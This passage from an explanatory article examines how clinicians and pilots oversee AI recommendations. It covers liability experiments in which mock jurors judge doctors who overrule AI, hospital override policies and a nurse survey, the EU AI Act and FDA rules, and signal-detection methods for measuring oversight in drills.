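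Hints may also save time. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots who received hints before a recommendation decided an average of 82 seconds faster than those who saw only a recommendation. Many of these pilots had already chosen Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, so the AI only confirmed their plan. With eight pilots in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Hints saved less time in the other scenarios, where the pilots had prepared for a different emergency or had to deal with a failed engine first.

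All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, the AI's first choice, so there is no sign that hints led them to reject good advice. This was a weak test, because nearly all the pilots without AI also chose Casablanca.

Seventeen pilots found AI recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty valued the quick overview of information most. One suggested showing the AI's choice only after the pilots had made theirs, just as a captain should hold back an opinion until the first officer has spoken. Because the pilots worked alone, the experiment does not show whether better preparation would make a first officer more willing to object.

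From the start of the shift, similar support on the ward could show the patient's weight, the date it was measured and the trend in her blood pressure. The junior doctor would then know the weight before a dose appeared and could check the dose in a few seconds instead of 15.

### What jurors make of a doctor who overrules an AI

A junior doctor who objects to an AI recommendation also risks being judged unfavorably in court later. Juries usually decide malpractice trials in the United States, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

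Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 US adults. In their scenario, a doctor was treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the woman in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

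| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed the AI, nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the AI, standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the AI, nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreeing with the AI. In 2020, agreeing raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. By 2023, these effects had fallen to 0.42 and 0.29 among the Americans. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the researchers had also changed the instructions and how they recruited participants. The German adults scored doctors almost the same whether they accepted or rejected a nonstandard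 recommendation.

Experiments about radiologists found a larger penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, 56% sided with the patient. That figure was 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% if the AI had found it. Telling participants how often the AI wrongly clears a scan lowered the 50% figure to about a third.

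The order of work also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a second experiment from the same group, published in March 2026. In it, the AI correctly flagged a bleed on a scan, but the radiologist saw none. The radiologist had failed in their duty according to 106 of the 142 people told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and 74 of the 140 told that the radiologist read it both before and after. These counts come from the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The experiment cannot show whether jurors valued the early reading or just the second look.

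The online participants read short summaries, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate with other jurors. All the cases ended in harm. A doctor who correctly overrules an AI usually has no injured patient to sue her, so juries mostly see cases where overruling the AI turned out badly. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, argues that this pushes radiologists to agree with the AI and leaves patients to bear the cost of needless scans.

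A hospital can reduce that pressure by recording first judgements and the AI's known error rate, and by promising not to discipline anyone for a reasonable objection. If such a promise cut the junior doctor's personal penalty from 20 to 5, her challenge threshold would fall from 0.34 to about 0.16. She would then question a dose she thought 30% likely to be wrong. The hospital cannot guarantee how a jury will decide, and in an emergency there may be no time for the two readings that jurors seem to favour.

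### Override rules on paper and on the ward

Staff have to know about a promise like this and believe it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which retells a *Wall Street Journal* story, describes a sepsis alert that Melissa Beebe received for a cancer patient at UC Davis Medical Center in California. She was sure the alert was wrong because it had not accounted for his leukaemia. However, she understood that she needed a physician's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew his blood, at some risk of infection, and the test was negative.

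UC Davis described its rules differently. It said it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. It said a nurse with strong doubts should use her judgement and contact the physician. Beebe may have misunderstood the policy, or managers may have applied it more strictly than the hospital intended, but in either case nurses who think they need permission to override will act accordingly.

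Testing every patient flagged by such an alert could be sensible even if only one in ten alerts is right, so a negative test does not prove that drawing the blood was a mistake. Beebe's stronger complaint is that she could not find out why the alert had fired, and so could not judge whether it was right about her patient.

National Nurses United, a union that campaigns on hospital AI, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. According to Becker's, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% (about one in 13 of all the nurses surveyed) could not override it at all. Nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and the survey did not establish whether the AI or the nurse was right.

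Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at Kaiser Permanente, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false and that staff must assess every one. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. An alert that is right half the time is worth checking, unless doing so takes a nurse away from a sicker patient. Independent evaluations also found that a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic was less accurate than its marketing suggested. Epic cites studies in which the model improved outcomes and says a newer version performs better.

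People may also reject AI advice too readily. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists, half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only 3% said they trusted it when it disagreed. If they act on that, the AI will rarely correct their mistakes. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, sees promise in sepsis models that combine small changes a nurse could miss. He also worries that companies build tools without consulting nurses.

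In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the advocacy group AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) argue that nurses often receive untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible for errors. A clear rule could let any nurse pause an AI-triggered action for up to two minutes and make a named doctor responsible for deciding whether to cancel it. Hart could have used such a pause without defying anyone. The rule would delay treatment by up to two minutes each time a nurse paused a correct action, so it would suit fluids for suspected sepsis better than a drug for a failing heart.

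### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

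These duties do not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include systems that sort emergency calls or prioritise emergency patients. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, a group that included many medical devices in the original Act, the date is 2 August 2028.

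Article 14 covers more than the right to override an AI, but awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. In the experiment on classifying cells, information about the AI's errors hardly helped people catch them. A provider could meet the requirement for a stop function by adding a button, even if junior staff are afraid to press it. Much will depend on whether hospitals give overseers real authority and support.

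The US rules address the product more than the team. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that health professionals do not rely primarily on a recommendation and can independently review its basis. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of the law in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

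The FDA considers that professionals may be unable to carry out this review when a decision is time-critical, so it generally still regulates software for such decisions as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this point from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and left unclear which decisions count as time-critical. According to Cooley, one example is a recommendation that needs a response within 24 hours, so the category includes far more than decisions that take seconds or minutes. The FDA also relaxed its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says this change does not cover software that predicts a time-critical event.

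The AI on the ward would therefore almost certainly be a medical device. The manufacturer would have to meet the FDA's requirements, but that would not determine who may stop the pump or whether the junior doctor dares to ask. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies, criticises the FDA for citing only a 2004 aerospace article to support its concern about automation bias. That article is weak evidence, but the mammography and X-ray experiments since then support the concern.

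More regulatory changes are likely. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative-AI devices in August (FDA, 2026), and Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on them (*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the paper's proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Neither criterion directly covers how long staff have to catch the error.

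Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to AI in aircraft, but the Act requires the European Commission to take its requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing aviation rules. 2024 guidance from the European regulator EASA sorts AI systems partly by how much authority the human user keeps, and in November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety warns against treating AI as a person and keeps responsibility with the people who design and operate it. Keeping responsibility with people fits the practice of giving each pilot a defined role, but a first officer still needs to know when to override a particular tool.

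### How to measure oversight

A hospital could find out how many AI errors its staff would stop by running drills in which some recommendations contain deliberate errors. A written policy or a working stop button is little evidence of this. Airport security runs a similar test, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The hospital drills should use simulated patients, so that a missed error harms nobody.

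The drills need right recommendations as well, or a team that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, propose a suitable method for tests of office work with AI. It comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general readiness to object. With H for the share of wrong doses that staff dispute and F for the share of right doses they dispute,

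sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

caution = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Higher caution means staff are slower to object.

| Team | Wrong doses disputed | Right doses disputed | Sensitivity | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With time to look | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| At a glance | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| After a campaign to speak up | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

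The campaign in the last row made the team more willing to object but no better at recognising errors. If the AI gets 5% of doses wrong, the team catches five more errors per 1,000 doses and makes 95 more needless objections. A hospital that counted only the errors caught would judge the campaign a success.

Small drills are weak evidence of how reliably a team catches wrong recommendations. A team that catches all ten deliberate errors could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 10%, the team would have to catch 29 errors without a miss. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the drill would need 580 recommendations. Making errors more common would shorten the drill but would also keep staff unusually alert.

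Timing needs its own measure. Peh and colleagues record speed but leave it out of the score, because someone who passes on the AI's work unread will always be fastest. In an emergency, it is more useful to measure the time from the recommendation to a correct objection, and from that objection to the moment the action stops. Averages can also mislead. If a pump starts after 30 seconds, and half the objections come at 10 seconds and half at 40, the average of 25 seconds looks safe even though half the objections come too late.

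Results by rank show which staff are letting errors through. Suppose senior doctors stop 90% of the deliberate errors they face and junior doctors stop 40%. If both groups face the same number, the overall figure is 65%, which hides the junior doctors' low rate. The hospital should also ask those who stayed silent whether they had noticed the error. Better displays would help those who missed it, while protection from blame would help those who noticed but didn't speak up. The hospital should not reward departments for low error counts. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting any.

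*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues against judging medical AI mainly by whether people accept or reject its output. A doctor may follow half of a recommendation, or a wrong diagnosis may prompt a test that reveals the right one, and a score based on acceptance would miss both. In experiments, the AI usually advises someone who is already studying the case, but in a hospital its advice may interrupt other work or arrive after the doctor has placed an order. Clinicians may also use it for other purposes, such as explaining a decision to a patient.

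Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep reliance scores, and it is worth counting whether someone stops a pump that is about to deliver a double dose. But a drill should also record what happened to the simulated patient. If a junior doctor halves the dose, or starts the infusion while a nurse checks the weight, she has neither accepted nor rejected the advice, and the patient's blood pressure would show whether that was a good compromise.
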